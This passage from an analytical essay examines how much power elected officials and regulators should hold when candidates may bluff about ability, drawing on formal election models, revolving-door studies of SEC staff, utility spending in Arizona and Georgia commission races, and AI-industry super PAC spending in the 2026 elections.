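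This is because dispersing power no longer makes winning less attractive, but it still reduces the harm that a bluffer expects to do, since a bad reform from someone with half the power is only half carried out. Expected harm deters candidates from bluffing, so when it falls, more of them bluff. All three effects then favour concentrating power.

Suppose *θ* is again 0.6, but the winner enjoys all the spoils however the constitution divides power. Under equal power shares, bluffing reaches its limit and the voters gain nothing. Under full concentration they gain 0.046, the same as before, since the loser has neither power nor spoils in either version. The best *ρ* rises from 0.63 to 1. The turning point comes when the loser gets a little over a quarter of the spoils that would match his or her share of power.

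But voters still do worse than the 0.086 they could get if the winner shared both power and spoils. Full concentration is best here only because the alternative is to share power without sharing the spoils. A reformer who divides an office's legal powers but leaves all its prestige with one person could make campaigns less honest.

### Voters who disagree

Grunewald and colleagues also replace the single voter with many voters who value a successful reform differently. The candidate the median voter prefers wins, and candidates behave as they did before, so the results carry over. They still hold if the winner's power depends partly on the size of the victory, as it does where important laws need a supermajority. The paper describes this extension in words but omits the proofs.

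When voters disagree about a reform, an older argument also applies, that dispersing power protects minorities. Suppose a majority benefits from the hospital overhaul and a minority only pays for it. If the constitution's designers give enough extra weight to the minority, they should limit the winner's power even when voters can see each candidate's ability perfectly. Hidden motives are a separate reason to limit it. When both reasons apply, the best *ρ* is never higher than it would be with either reason alone, and it is usually lower.

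### Power in proportion to votes

These results depend on hidden ability and motives, as a model without them shows. In *Power Sharing and Electoral Equilibrium*, Saporiti (2013) models two parties that share power in proportion to their votes, so the adopted policy is the average of their platforms, weighted by votes. Voters know what they want and what each policy would do for them. Each party puts a weight *λ* on its share of the vote and 1 − *λ* on getting policy close to its own ideal.

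Saporiti works through a case in which voters' ideal policies are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If *λ* is the same for both parties and below 1/2, the left party proposes *λ*/[2(1 − *λ*)] and the right party proposes 1 minus that amount. With *λ* = 0.2, the platforms are 0.125 and 0.875. Parties that care only about policy propose 0 and 1, because each exaggerates to pull the average towards its side. If *λ* is 1/2 or more, both propose the median voter's ideal of 0.5.

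Yet the parties split the vote equally in all these cases, so the adopted policy is always 0.5. Winner-takes-all would produce the same policy with less exaggerated platforms. In the model of Grunewald and colleagues, by contrast, dispersing power makes campaigns more honest and changes which policy voters get. The difference comes mainly from what voters know. Saporiti's voters lose nothing from exaggerated platforms because they can see through them, whereas voters in the other model can't observe candidates' ability and may elect one who is bluffing.

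Saporiti also finds that proportional sharing can leave an election with no stable outcome when the parties' motives differ. In his example, the left party has a weight of 11/21 on votes and an ideal policy of 0.2, while the right party has a weight of 4/10 and an ideal of 0.8. The obvious candidates for a stable pair of platforms, 0.55 and 0.67, fail because the right party could raise its vote share from 39 per cent to about 55 per cent by moving to just below 0.55. The adopted policy would move away from the party's ideal, from about 0.60 to 0.55, but the extra votes would more than compensate. No other pair is stable either. A fixed *ρ*, which doesn't depend on the margin of victory, avoids this problem.

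### Promises, conduct and divided tasks

The case for dispersing power also depends on candidates keeping their promises. Grunewald and colleagues say their results hold even if promises bind only some of the time, as long as campaigns give voters some information. They contrast their model with Timothy Besley and Michael Smart's 2007 model, in which promises never bind and voters judge politicians by what they do in office.

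Besley and Smart studied limits on incumbents, such as caps on the size of government. A cap reduces how much a self-interested incumbent can take while still passing for an honest one. Some incumbents therefore stop pretending and take as much as they can, which hurts voters now but helps them identify whom to remove. Removing an incumbent helps voters most when the replacement is likely to be honest. Most of the limits therefore help only when politicians are mainly public-spirited, which is nearly the reverse of the conclusion about *ρ*.

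Both models are partly right, since real voters learn from campaigns and from conduct in office. Whether to limit an office's power depends on which source matters more. Grunewald and colleagues suggest combining the two in a model with repeated elections.

*Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) covers the extreme case in which candidates care only about winning. Each candidate has private information about which policy would work best. At best, voters do as well as if they always elected one candidate who used only his own information, even though they could in principle benefit from both candidates' information. This can happen when the better candidate proposes the policy that looks best given his information, while the other ignores hers and proposes the policy that looked best before she received it. Voters then always elect the better candidate.

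The hospital example approaches a similar limit. As *θ* grows without bound, the best *ρ* falls towards 1/2 and the voters' gain falls towards 0.08, which is what one randomly chosen candidate would achieve by acting on private knowledge of his or her own ability. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had argued in 2004 that randomly chosen judges, rather than elected politicians, should make some decisions. In the model of Grunewald and colleagues, an election with the right *ρ* always does better than a lottery, but the advantage is tiny when candidates are very ambitious.

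A constitution can also divide power by task, which a single number such as *ρ* does not capture. One governor might run both the hospitals and the police, or voters might elect a separate head for each. *Unified versus Divided Political Authority* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that a single office-holder works harder in total but divides the effort between tasks in a way that suits voters less. Voters also learn more about a single office-holder but have less freedom to use what they learn, because they cannot keep someone in charge of the hospitals and remove the same person from the police.

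### A comparison of 18 democracies

Grunewald and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in 18 established democracies. They measured concentration with the political scientist Arend Lijphart's index of how easily one party can take complete control of a government, based on the years 1945 to 1996. They measured the conflict of interest with a 2004 survey that asked whether most politicians are in politics only for personal gain. They measured voters' welfare by average growth in income per person from 2005 to 2013, controlling for earlier growth and for income in 2004.

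Concentration on its own had no clear relationship with growth. The pattern appeared when they let the relationship vary with the conflict of interest. With both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of moving from the least to the most concentrated system was

4.224 − 9.530 × (conflict of interest)

percentage points of growth a year. The effect is positive where people trust politicians' motives most, reaches zero at a conflict of about 0.44 and falls to −5.3 where people trust them least. Both coefficients are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the direction of the pattern is what the model predicts. It does not fit Besley and Smart's model, in which limits on politicians help most when the politicians are honest.

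These effects are implausibly large. Average growth in the 18 countries ranged only from about −0.6 to 2.4 per cent a year, a spread of three points, so a constitution could hardly add four points or subtract five. The estimates are for extreme combinations of values that few or none of the countries have. The regression also estimates six numbers from only 18 observations, so one or two unusual countries could change the results considerably.

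A simpler comparison, in which Grunewald and colleagues split the countries at the median level of distrust, supports only half of the prediction. Among the nine more distrustful countries, which included France, Japan and Spain, those with more concentrated systems grew more slowly. Among the nine more trusting ones, which included Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, concentration was only weakly related to growth. The benefit of concentration under trusted politicians appears mainly in the full regression.

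The period includes the financial crisis, which hurt some countries for reasons unrelated to how they share power. The *p*-value of the interaction stayed below 0.085 when any combination of Ireland, Spain and Portugal was left out, which is weaker support than the main result. Controlling for general trust between people made no difference. Most other measures of concentration gave similar results, but a classification of electoral systems did not (*p* = 0.22). Nor did a measure of confidence in political parties from the World Values Survey, which covered only ten of the countries (*p* = 0.38). The Eurobarometer measure of trust in parties gave a significant result for 11 countries, but not in the later version with 16 countries.

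Even a reliable correlation would not establish the mechanism. Politicians whom people distrust may do more damage with concentrated power because they steal more, without any bluffing in campaigns, and the survey question cannot distinguish a love of office from a love of money. Grunewald and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the exercise as an illustration. They found no sign that countries had already adjusted their constitutions to their politicians. Such adjustment would have given the more distrustful countries less concentrated systems, but the correlation between distrust and concentration was weakly positive, at 0.20, and far from significant.

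## What office-holders want and how campaigns affect who gets office

The comparison of 18 democracies measured politicians' motives through voters' opinions of them. The evidence on regulators' motives is better. Payroll records show what pay they turn down, court files show how hard they pursue a case, and their next jobs show who valued their work. Most of this evidence concerns American financial regulators, and none of it measures *θ* directly.

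### Four motives

A regulator can want at least four things, which the election model compresses into one number.

The wish to keep the office is closest to *θ*. Officials who need reappointment have a reason to please whoever grants it, be it a minister, a legislature or the voters. Those who want a later job in industry have a reason to please the firms they regulate, but they get the job only after leaving office.

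Professional reputation is the respect of other engineers, scientists or lawyers. Careful work usually earns it, but if most of the profession works for the industry, the profession's opinion may not be very independent. The last motive is commitment to the agency's mission. The inspector who pressed his warning about Davis-Besse had little to gain by it. But an official devoted to preventing every accident may refuse too many sound applications.

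Office-holders' motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A lawyer who wins a large penalty pleases her superiors, impresses her profession, attracts employers and protects the public all at once.

### Lawyers who leave the SEC

Some regulators may get industry jobs by going easy on firms, and others by proving to be tough opponents. To test these explanations, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

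Since 93 per cent of the cases ended in settlements, counting wins would have shown little. The study instead measured toughness by the size of the damages, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts, but they did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

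The pattern was much clearer for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC, where their SEC experience was worth most. These lawyers had been the toughest enforcers. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firm specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

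However, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may matter more than skill in those settings.

Talented lawyers might win bigger penalties and also get better job offers, without the offers influencing their work. deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and an elite legal education, which only partly addresses this. A bigger problem is that the SEC does not publish the names of people it investigated but never charged. A lawyer could do someone a favour by dropping the matter early, and it would never appear in the data.

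The employers in this study were also unusual, because a law firm that defends companies gains business when enforcement is tough, while a reactor operator doesn't. The offshore inspector in Louisiana was negotiating with the company he inspected, so the SEC result may not carry over to regulators whose most likely next employers are their licence holders.

Former regulators can also influence the colleagues they leave behind. SEC staff write to companies to question their public filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found that companies that used former SEC lawyers to respond had about 32 per cent lower odds of amending the filing than those that used other lawyers. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the difference, which suggests that friendships helped, although these lawyers also know best what the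 reviewers currently care about.

### Officials who turn down pay

Studies of the jobs people ended up in cannot easily show what they wanted beforehand. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) addresses this problem using the payroll records of 22 million federal employees. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer. The law treats officials as senior once their basic pay reaches a cutoff, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want the option of moving to industry therefore have a reason to keep their pay just below the cutoff.

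Pay clustered just below the cutoff in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of regulators in these agencies respond to the incentive to stay below it, giving up an average of about $6,400 in pay. These regulators had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, but accepted fewer as they approached the cutoff.

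The SEC provides the best test because the restriction did not cover its staff until after 2013. Pay there clustered below the cutoff only once the exemption ended. SEC lawyers already above the cutoff, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, then increased their enforcement relative to those below it. This is evidence against the idea that the hope of an industry job makes lawyers tougher, because that would predict less enforcement from the lawyers above the cutoff.

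Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clustering issued fewer rules and required less paperwork in the rules they issued. That comparison is weaker because those agencies differ from others in many ways, such as having more freedom from White House review and attracting more lobbying.

The two SEC studies can both be right. A lawyer who hopes to leave might start fewer cases but fight hard in those that go ahead, which are the only ones deHaan and colleagues could observe. The cases nobody starts are probably the greater worry for a safety regulator.

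### Terms, pay and bans

Four common rules about regulators' careers affect all four motives. The table shows the likely direction of each effect. Most entries are deductions, because there is little direct evidence on regulators.

| Rule | Keeping the office | Later industry job | Professional reputation | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer term | Matters less until the term nears its end | Matters less at first | Matters more, since more results arrive during the term | Suits people with long projects |
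| No reappointment | Stops mattering | Matters more | Matters more | Little direct effect |
| Higher pay | Matters more | Matters less | Little direct effect | Might attract people who come for the money |
| Ban on industry jobs | Matters more, since leaving costs more | Matters less | Matters less, since fewer employers can reward it | Deters some experts, but those who still apply may care more about the mission |

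The best evidence on term length comes from legislators. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied members of the Argentine Congress who were assigned terms of different lengths by lot. Those with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had more time to benefit from the effort. A single long term also means that officials don't need to please anyone to be reappointed, which is one reason members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot return. But officials who cannot be reappointed will start thinking about who will employ them next.

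Higher pay does not necessarily attract less committed applicants. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment in which a Mexican government programme advertised the same jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted more able applicants, who were no less inclined towards public service. However, the jobs were in community development, where no industry was waiting to hire people away at several times the salary.

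Bans on later employment seem to do less than either side of the debate assumes. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the one-year restriction would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay below the level at which the restriction applies. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* finds that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law restricted those who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research that found restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners.

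De Chiara and Schwarz point out that some regulators accept low salaries because they expect a good job in industry afterwards, so a complete ban on such moves would mean paying them more. They prefer a conditional restriction that still lets skilled officials take some industry jobs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues for different limits depending on the agency an official leaves and the role he or she takes. For instance, a rule against contacting former colleagues would address the problem with the SEC's letters without stopping an engineer from designing safer reactors.

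A revolving-door ban meant to prevent capture also makes the office more valuable to its holder, so it could raise *θ* in the election model.

### When campaigns reveal ability

A campaign reveals ability when able candidates can do something that others cannot easily copy, such as explain a past decision under hostile questioning or point to a long public record. Promises do not reveal ability unless someone checks them, because one candidate can make them just as easily as another.

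Suppose half the candidates for a seat on the licensing body can judge a safety case well and half cannot. All of them promise to approve sound systems twice as fast without ever releasing a dangerous one. If voters learn nothing else, they choose an able candidate half the time. If debates and reporters expose 60 per cent of the weak candidates and none of the able ones, 71 per cent of the remaining candidates are able (0.5 out of 0.7). If advertising drowns out most of that scrutiny and only 20 per cent of the weak candidates are exposed, the figure drops to 56 per cent. If the campaign discredits 60 per cent of both groups, the figure is 50 per cent, the same as if voters had learned nothing.

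Bold promises help candidates most when the results will come after the next vote, or when a candidate will need colleagues' support to deliver and can blame them for failure. Both conditions are common on commissions that oversee technologies that develop slowly.

A regulated utility knows far more than the public about how a candidate is likely to treat it. Voters who can see which candidate it funds therefore learn something useful, and they might reasonably vote for the opponent. This gives the utility a reason to hide its support behind groups with neutral names. Voters then hear its message without learning who paid for it, which is the most informative fact about the message.

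### Arizona, 2014

Arizona voters elect the five members of the Arizona Corporation Commission, which sets electricity prices. Two seats were open in 2014. According to KFYI's *APS Admits to Spending Millions on 2014 Election* (2019), the state was then fighting over net metering, the rules for crediting households that send solar power to the grid. Two groups, the Arizona Free Enterprise Club and Save Our Future Now, reported spending $3.2 million to elect the Republicans Tom Forese and Doug Little, who both won. The groups refused to name their donors, and Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, would neither confirm nor deny donating.

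Arizona Public Service (2019) answered after more than four years, disclosing in a letter to the commission that its parent company, Pinnacle West, had given $10.7 million to organisations active in the 2014 commission race and another $4.2 million in 2016. The utility's outside lobbying cost only about $0.7 million in 2014. According to the Arizona Daily Star, nearly $5.9 million of the 2014 money went to the Free Enterprise Club, $3.5 million to Save Our Future Now and nearly $1.4 million to a cattle feeders' association. Arizona law forbids companies to give to candidates, but not to groups like these. The utility emphasised that the money came from shareholders' earnings, not customers' bills.

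One commissioner, Bob Burns, had tried for years to force the disclosure. The utility fought him in court and won, because a judge held that a single commissioner had only limited authority to issue and enforce subpoenas. After the 2018 election, two colleagues joined him, and the utility yielded to the majority of three. Until then, the need for a majority had protected the utility from an inquiry into how it had influenced voters. Demanding a document does little harm even if it proves unnecessary, so there is a good case for letting any one member do it.

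The effect of the $10.7 million is much harder to determine. Republicans also won the governorship and the attorney general's office in 2014, so Forese and Little might have won without it. In December 2016 the commission replaced net metering with lower payments for solar power, as the utility had wanted, but Nevada and Hawaii, where governors appoint the commissioners, had cut their solar payments a year earlier.

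### Georgia, 2025 and 2026

Georgia's Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's only privately owned electric utility. Republicans held all five seats until November 2025, when two Democrats defeated incumbents, each with nearly 63 per cent of the vote, in an off-year election that followed a court case. Alicia Johnson beat Tim Echols by 980,471 votes to 582,400, and Peter Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson by 982,158 to 578,475, according to the audited count in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025).

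The campaign was about the price of electricity. Georgia Power had raised bills six times in recent years, and a typical household was paying more than $175 a month (Amy, 2025, *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out*). The Republicans pointed to a three-year freeze in base rates and warned that environmental mandates would raise costs. Turnout was 30 per cent of the previous year's presidential vote, and city elections on the same day drew Democrats to the polls.

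Georgia bars regulated utilities from donating to commission candidates, but their employees may donate. The Current GA's *Georgia energy workers donate thousands to GOP regulators* (2025) counted at least $77,000 from energy utility staff to the two incumbents. These donations made up almost a quarter of Fitz Johnson's funds but only about 6 per cent of Echols's. A law firm that often represents Georgia Power contributed more than $87,000 through its lawyers and its political committee. *Georgia PSC incumbents take majority of campaign money from regulated utility interests*, by the Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against utilities' political influence, puts the incumbents' shares from utility interests at 87 and 61 per cent. It covers only donations since January 2024 and seems to count a much wider set of donors.

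Environmental groups spent more than $3 million to elect the Democrats in 2025, over three times what all four candidates had in their own campaign accounts, so the result was not a victory of voters over money.

One episode from the campaign shows how hard it is to trace influence through donations. The president of a short railroad gave $39,300 to Echols and Fitz Johnson from May 2022 onwards. In September 2024 the commission let his company take private land for a new line. All five commissioners voted for it, so it would have passed without the votes of Echols and Johnson.

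Voters learned a lot from the campaign about who was angry at Georgia Power but little about who could judge its forecasts. Hubbard promised aggressive action to cut rates within a year, although he was joining a commission with a three-member Republican majority. He had won an unusual one-year term and had to run again almost immediately.

In November 2026 he beat Fitz Johnson a second time. Shelia Edwards, another Democrat, won an open seat against Josh Tolbert, giving the party a majority. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026) reports that pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills over the summer, but this apparently did not help the Republicans much. The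 side with more outside money lost that race, but Democrats were winning across the country that night.

The commission will not review Georgia Power's rates and profits again until 2028. Larger decisions take even longer to judge. The utility's two new reactors entered service about seven years late, and their cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. A commissioner on a six-year term could approve such a project and leave before voters knew how it had turned out.

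Elected regulators have later careers too. Tricia Pridemore, the Republican who gave up the seat that Edwards won, ran for Congress, lost, and now works for a company that builds data centres, according to Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*. Data centres are the main reason Georgia Power is expanding its grid. A rule on later employment would have to cover jobs like hers, though the job doesn't show that she favoured data centres while in office.

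### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent its campaign money on legislative elections, because legislators will decide whether an AI regulator exists and what it may do. It spent mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network on one side, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter safeguards. Regulated companies and their executives thus paid for both sides. A firm may sincerely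 want strict rules, but it may also expect them to burden its rivals more, so voters had reason to be careful with either side's message.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and gives Public First's own figure of over $63 million. A tracker by the writer Molly White recorded only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The networks' totals probably include state races and other costs. These are the best-documented contests:

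| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (groups linked to Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
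| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary (Public First) | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her later (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost the general election |

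Most of these figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. White also reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner. That total is weak evidence about AI, because crypto groups spent $64 million of the losing money on one Senate race in Ohio.

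The most expensive AI fight was over Bores, a co-author of New York's advanced AI law, the RAISE Act. He lost in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject regulation. Both networks then largely withdrew from direct support in general elections (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

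### What the results say about influence

By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates have won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided, and so have ten of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). These rates are almost no evidence of which network was more effective, because they also depend on how likely the candidates were to win without help. If a donor with no influence backed 40 candidates with a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight with a 25 per cent chance, about 41 of the 48 would win.

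Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, but the crypto industry's main super PAC is a clearer example. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman advertised the combined success rate.

The losses are no easier to interpret. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Graham would probably have lost votes in South Carolina even without AI money, but the money may have hurt her too. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", a nickname that only works if voters know who is paying. Disclosure let Andrews use the spending as evidence against Graham, which nobody could do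 in Arizona in 2014.

Helping a candidate win office does not guarantee their support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails.

The spending might instead work through fear. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores could decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and election records would not show that decision. This would be capture by threat, as in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model. But Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so legislators may now fear voters more than donors.

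Opponents of regulation also need less success than its supporters. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. A network that mainly wants to stop bills from passing could lose most of its contested races and still succeed. Better evidence of the money's effect would compare how legislators the network supported and similar legislators it did not support vote on AI bills, before and after the spending. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so its votes cannot be compared yet.

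### What this implies for concentration

In the election model, the more strongly candidates want office, the smaller the best share of power for the winner. Good pay, renewable terms and few good jobs afterwards all make a post more desirable to keep, so posts with these features should carry less individual authority than their legal duties alone would suggest.

Uninformative campaigns also weaken the case for concentration. Giving the winner more power helps only to the extent that the winner is better than the alternative. Suppose an able regulator does one unit of good with each unit of power and a weak one does one unit of harm. In the licensing example, the winner of a well-scrutinised campaign is able 71 per cent of the time, so each extra unit of power does 0.43 units of net good on average. If advertising lowers that chance to 56 per cent, the average falls to 0.11, about a quarter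 as much. Weak candidates also have less fear of exposure when campaigns are uninformative, so more of them will bluff.

Dividing a job among several people does not automatically make it less tempting. Each of Georgia's commissioners earns a full salary of about $131,000 a year and has separate prospects in industry. This comes close to dividing power without dividing the rewards of office, which can encourage bluffing. Dividing the job does reduce what a company would pay for one official's goodwill, though, because one vote in five is worth less than the authority to approve alone.

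A single administrator is easiest to justify when the term is long and not renewable, the candidates have records that outsiders can check, and any industry money behind them is public before one is chosen. If an agency fills its posts through campaigns like Arizona's in 2014, the case is much stronger for requiring several members to approve a release while letting any one of them demand documents.

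## Where the electoral model fits regulatory bodies and where it fails

Nobody votes for the members of the NRC or for Australia's Gene Technology Regulator, so advice from a model of elections may not apply to them. The model assumes that a public chooses between two rivals, that the rivals must keep their promises and that the loser keeps some power. None of these assumptions holds for regulators, but a designer can often find a rough substitute. The model also assumes that policies can be blended, that the status quo is safe and that losses are limited. When those assumptions fail, the model can give the wrong answer.

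### Appointers, nominees and promises

An appointer can take the voter's place in the model. Like voters, a president or minister cannot see candidates' ability and motives perfectly, and candidates have the same reason to impress whoever makes the appointment. The appointer can study past work that few voters would read, but may want a loyal official instead of an able one.

In the earlier licensing example, voters got an able official 71 per cent of the time when scrutiny exposed 60 per cent of weak candidates. Suppose an appointer's vetting exposes 80 per cent of weak candidates, but one post in five goes to a friend regardless of ability. The official is then able 77 per cent of the time. If two posts in five go to friends, the figure drops to 70 per cent, slightly worse than the election.

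Confirmation hearings are a weak form of election campaign. The U.S. Senate must confirm the president's choice of commissioner, and senators can question the nominee in public. But a hearing has only one candidate, so senators have to compare the nominee with whomever the president might send next. They may accept a mediocre nominee for fear of getting someone worse.

More rivals could make promises much more informative. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), consider candidates who know which action is best for the public and must keep their promises. If candidates promise only what they want, and most share the public's interests, voters can pick the action that most candidates promise. When 60 per cent of candidates share those interests, that action is right 68 per cent of the time with five candidates and 85 per cent with 25. If candidates will promise anything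 to get the job, they all promise whatever is popular, and adding more of them doesn't make their promises more informative.

A regulator often cannot make a binding promise about a case. In 1970 a federal appeals court set aside a Federal Trade Commission order because the commission's chairman had appeared to prejudge the case in a speech. A nominee who promised to approve a firm's system might likewise be barred from voting on it. Nominees can promise a general approach, such as faster reviews, but it is hard to tell whether they kept that promise. The public therefore has to learn about regulators mostly from what they do in office.

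### The loser's share

Minority-party commissioners resemble election losers who keep some power. The NRC's party limit leaves two of its five seats for them. Presidents have often let the other party's Senate leaders suggest names for such seats, though this is a long-standing custom and not a legal requirement.

The power of a minority with two of five seats depends on how often majority members vote with it. If the three majority members always vote together, the minority decides nothing. If the two minority members vote together and each majority member independently joins them in 10 per cent of contested cases, the minority wins 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). The majority's power share *ρ* is then about 0.73, although it holds 60 per cent of the seats.

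Minority commissioners also keep a full salary and title even when they lose every vote. In the election model, if winner and loser received equal rewards of office, nobody would gain by bluffing, and voters could safely give the winner all the power. In the hospital example with *θ* = 0.6, voters would then gain 0.128, compared with 0.086 at the best *ρ* when rewards are tied to power.

However, the arrangement removes the temptation to bluff only for a party that expects to hold seats either way. Individual candidates still have a reason to bluff, because whoever loses the contest for a commission seat gets neither salary nor vote.

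### A release cannot be split

A licensing body cannot partly release an engineered microbe in the way that a governor with 70 per cent of the power can carry out 70 per cent of a hospital reform. It could approve fewer sites, but the risk of harm may not shrink in proportion. Suppose a firm wants to use ten sites, and a dangerous microbe would escape from each with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others. The probability of at least one escape is 97 per cent with ten sites and 83 per cent with five. Approving five sites instead of ten therefore halves the benefit but removes only about a seventh of the risk.

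If a lottery sent each application to the winner with 70 per cent probability and to the loser otherwise, the average results would match the model's. Firms couldn't choose the more lenient official, but a single person would still decide each application.

In Grunewald and colleagues' model, some intermediate *ρ* is always better than choosing an official at random, so a weighted lottery is better than a fair one for decisions that cannot be blended. The model has no rule requiring both officials to agree, so it does not show that either lottery is better than a vote.

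Requiring both winner and loser to sign would be the more natural way to share power over a release. Winning would then bring no extra authority, so candidates would have little reason to bluff for it. Each release would also get two independent checks, with the same error rates as a two-level hierarchy. For all-or-nothing decisions, the arithmetic of voting rules is therefore a better guide than *ρ*.

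### When waiting is also a gamble

Grunewald, Hansen and Poenitzsch (2020), in *Political selection and the optimal concentration of political power*, describe harmful reforms as policy gambles. In their model, leaving policy unchanged is the safe choice, but regulators often have no safe choice. Japanese regulators gambled when they let Fukushima Daiichi keep running without better tsunami defences, and an agency gambles when it delays a vaccine during an epidemic.

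If everyone knows how much harm the status quo does, the model needs only a small change. Suppose the hospital overhaul costs 0.6 and leaving the hospitals alone causes an expected harm of 0.2. The overhaul is then worth trying if its chance of success exceeds 0.4, rather than 0.6.

The repair fails when bluffing goes in the other direction. Able candidates in the model want reform, so weaker ones propose reforms to look able. In licensing, finding a hidden fault takes skill, so refusing an application may look more impressive than granting it. Weak candidates would then promise refusals, and giving the winner more power would produce too many refusals. The public may admire refusals after an accident but approvals during a power shortage. A designer who does not know which the public will admire cannot predict whether concentrating power will encourage too many refusals or too many approvals.

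### Losses without a limit

In the hospital example, the worst result is a loss of 0.6, the cost of the overhaul. Now suppose that a failed overhaul does an extra 9 units of damage. A candidate with ability *a* should go ahead only if

*a* − 0.6 − 9(1 − *a*) > 0,

which requires *a* to exceed 0.96.

If candidates care about this damage as much as the public does, it deters many bluffers. When half of all candidates are self-interested, full concentration is then best as long as *θ* is below about 0.62, compared with 0.33 without the extra damage. A larger possible loss can therefore strengthen the case for giving one person all the power.

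That result depends on officials feeling the whole loss, which is doubtful. An official can lose a career only once, however many people die, and the damage may come abroad or decades later. If candidates ignore the extra damage and behave as before, those who propose an overhaul have an average ability of 0.8 even without any bluffing, so a fifth of their overhauls fail. Each unit of power they hold then leaves the public worse off by an average of 1.6 units (0.2 − 0.2 × 9). The public would do better to refuse every overhaul, whatever the value of *ρ*.

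If losses have no limit, comparing average welfare becomes impossible. Suppose a bad release does 2 units of harm with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. A body that releases 2.8 per cent of dangerous systems and one that releases 0.1 per cent then have the same infinite expected loss, although the second is safer.

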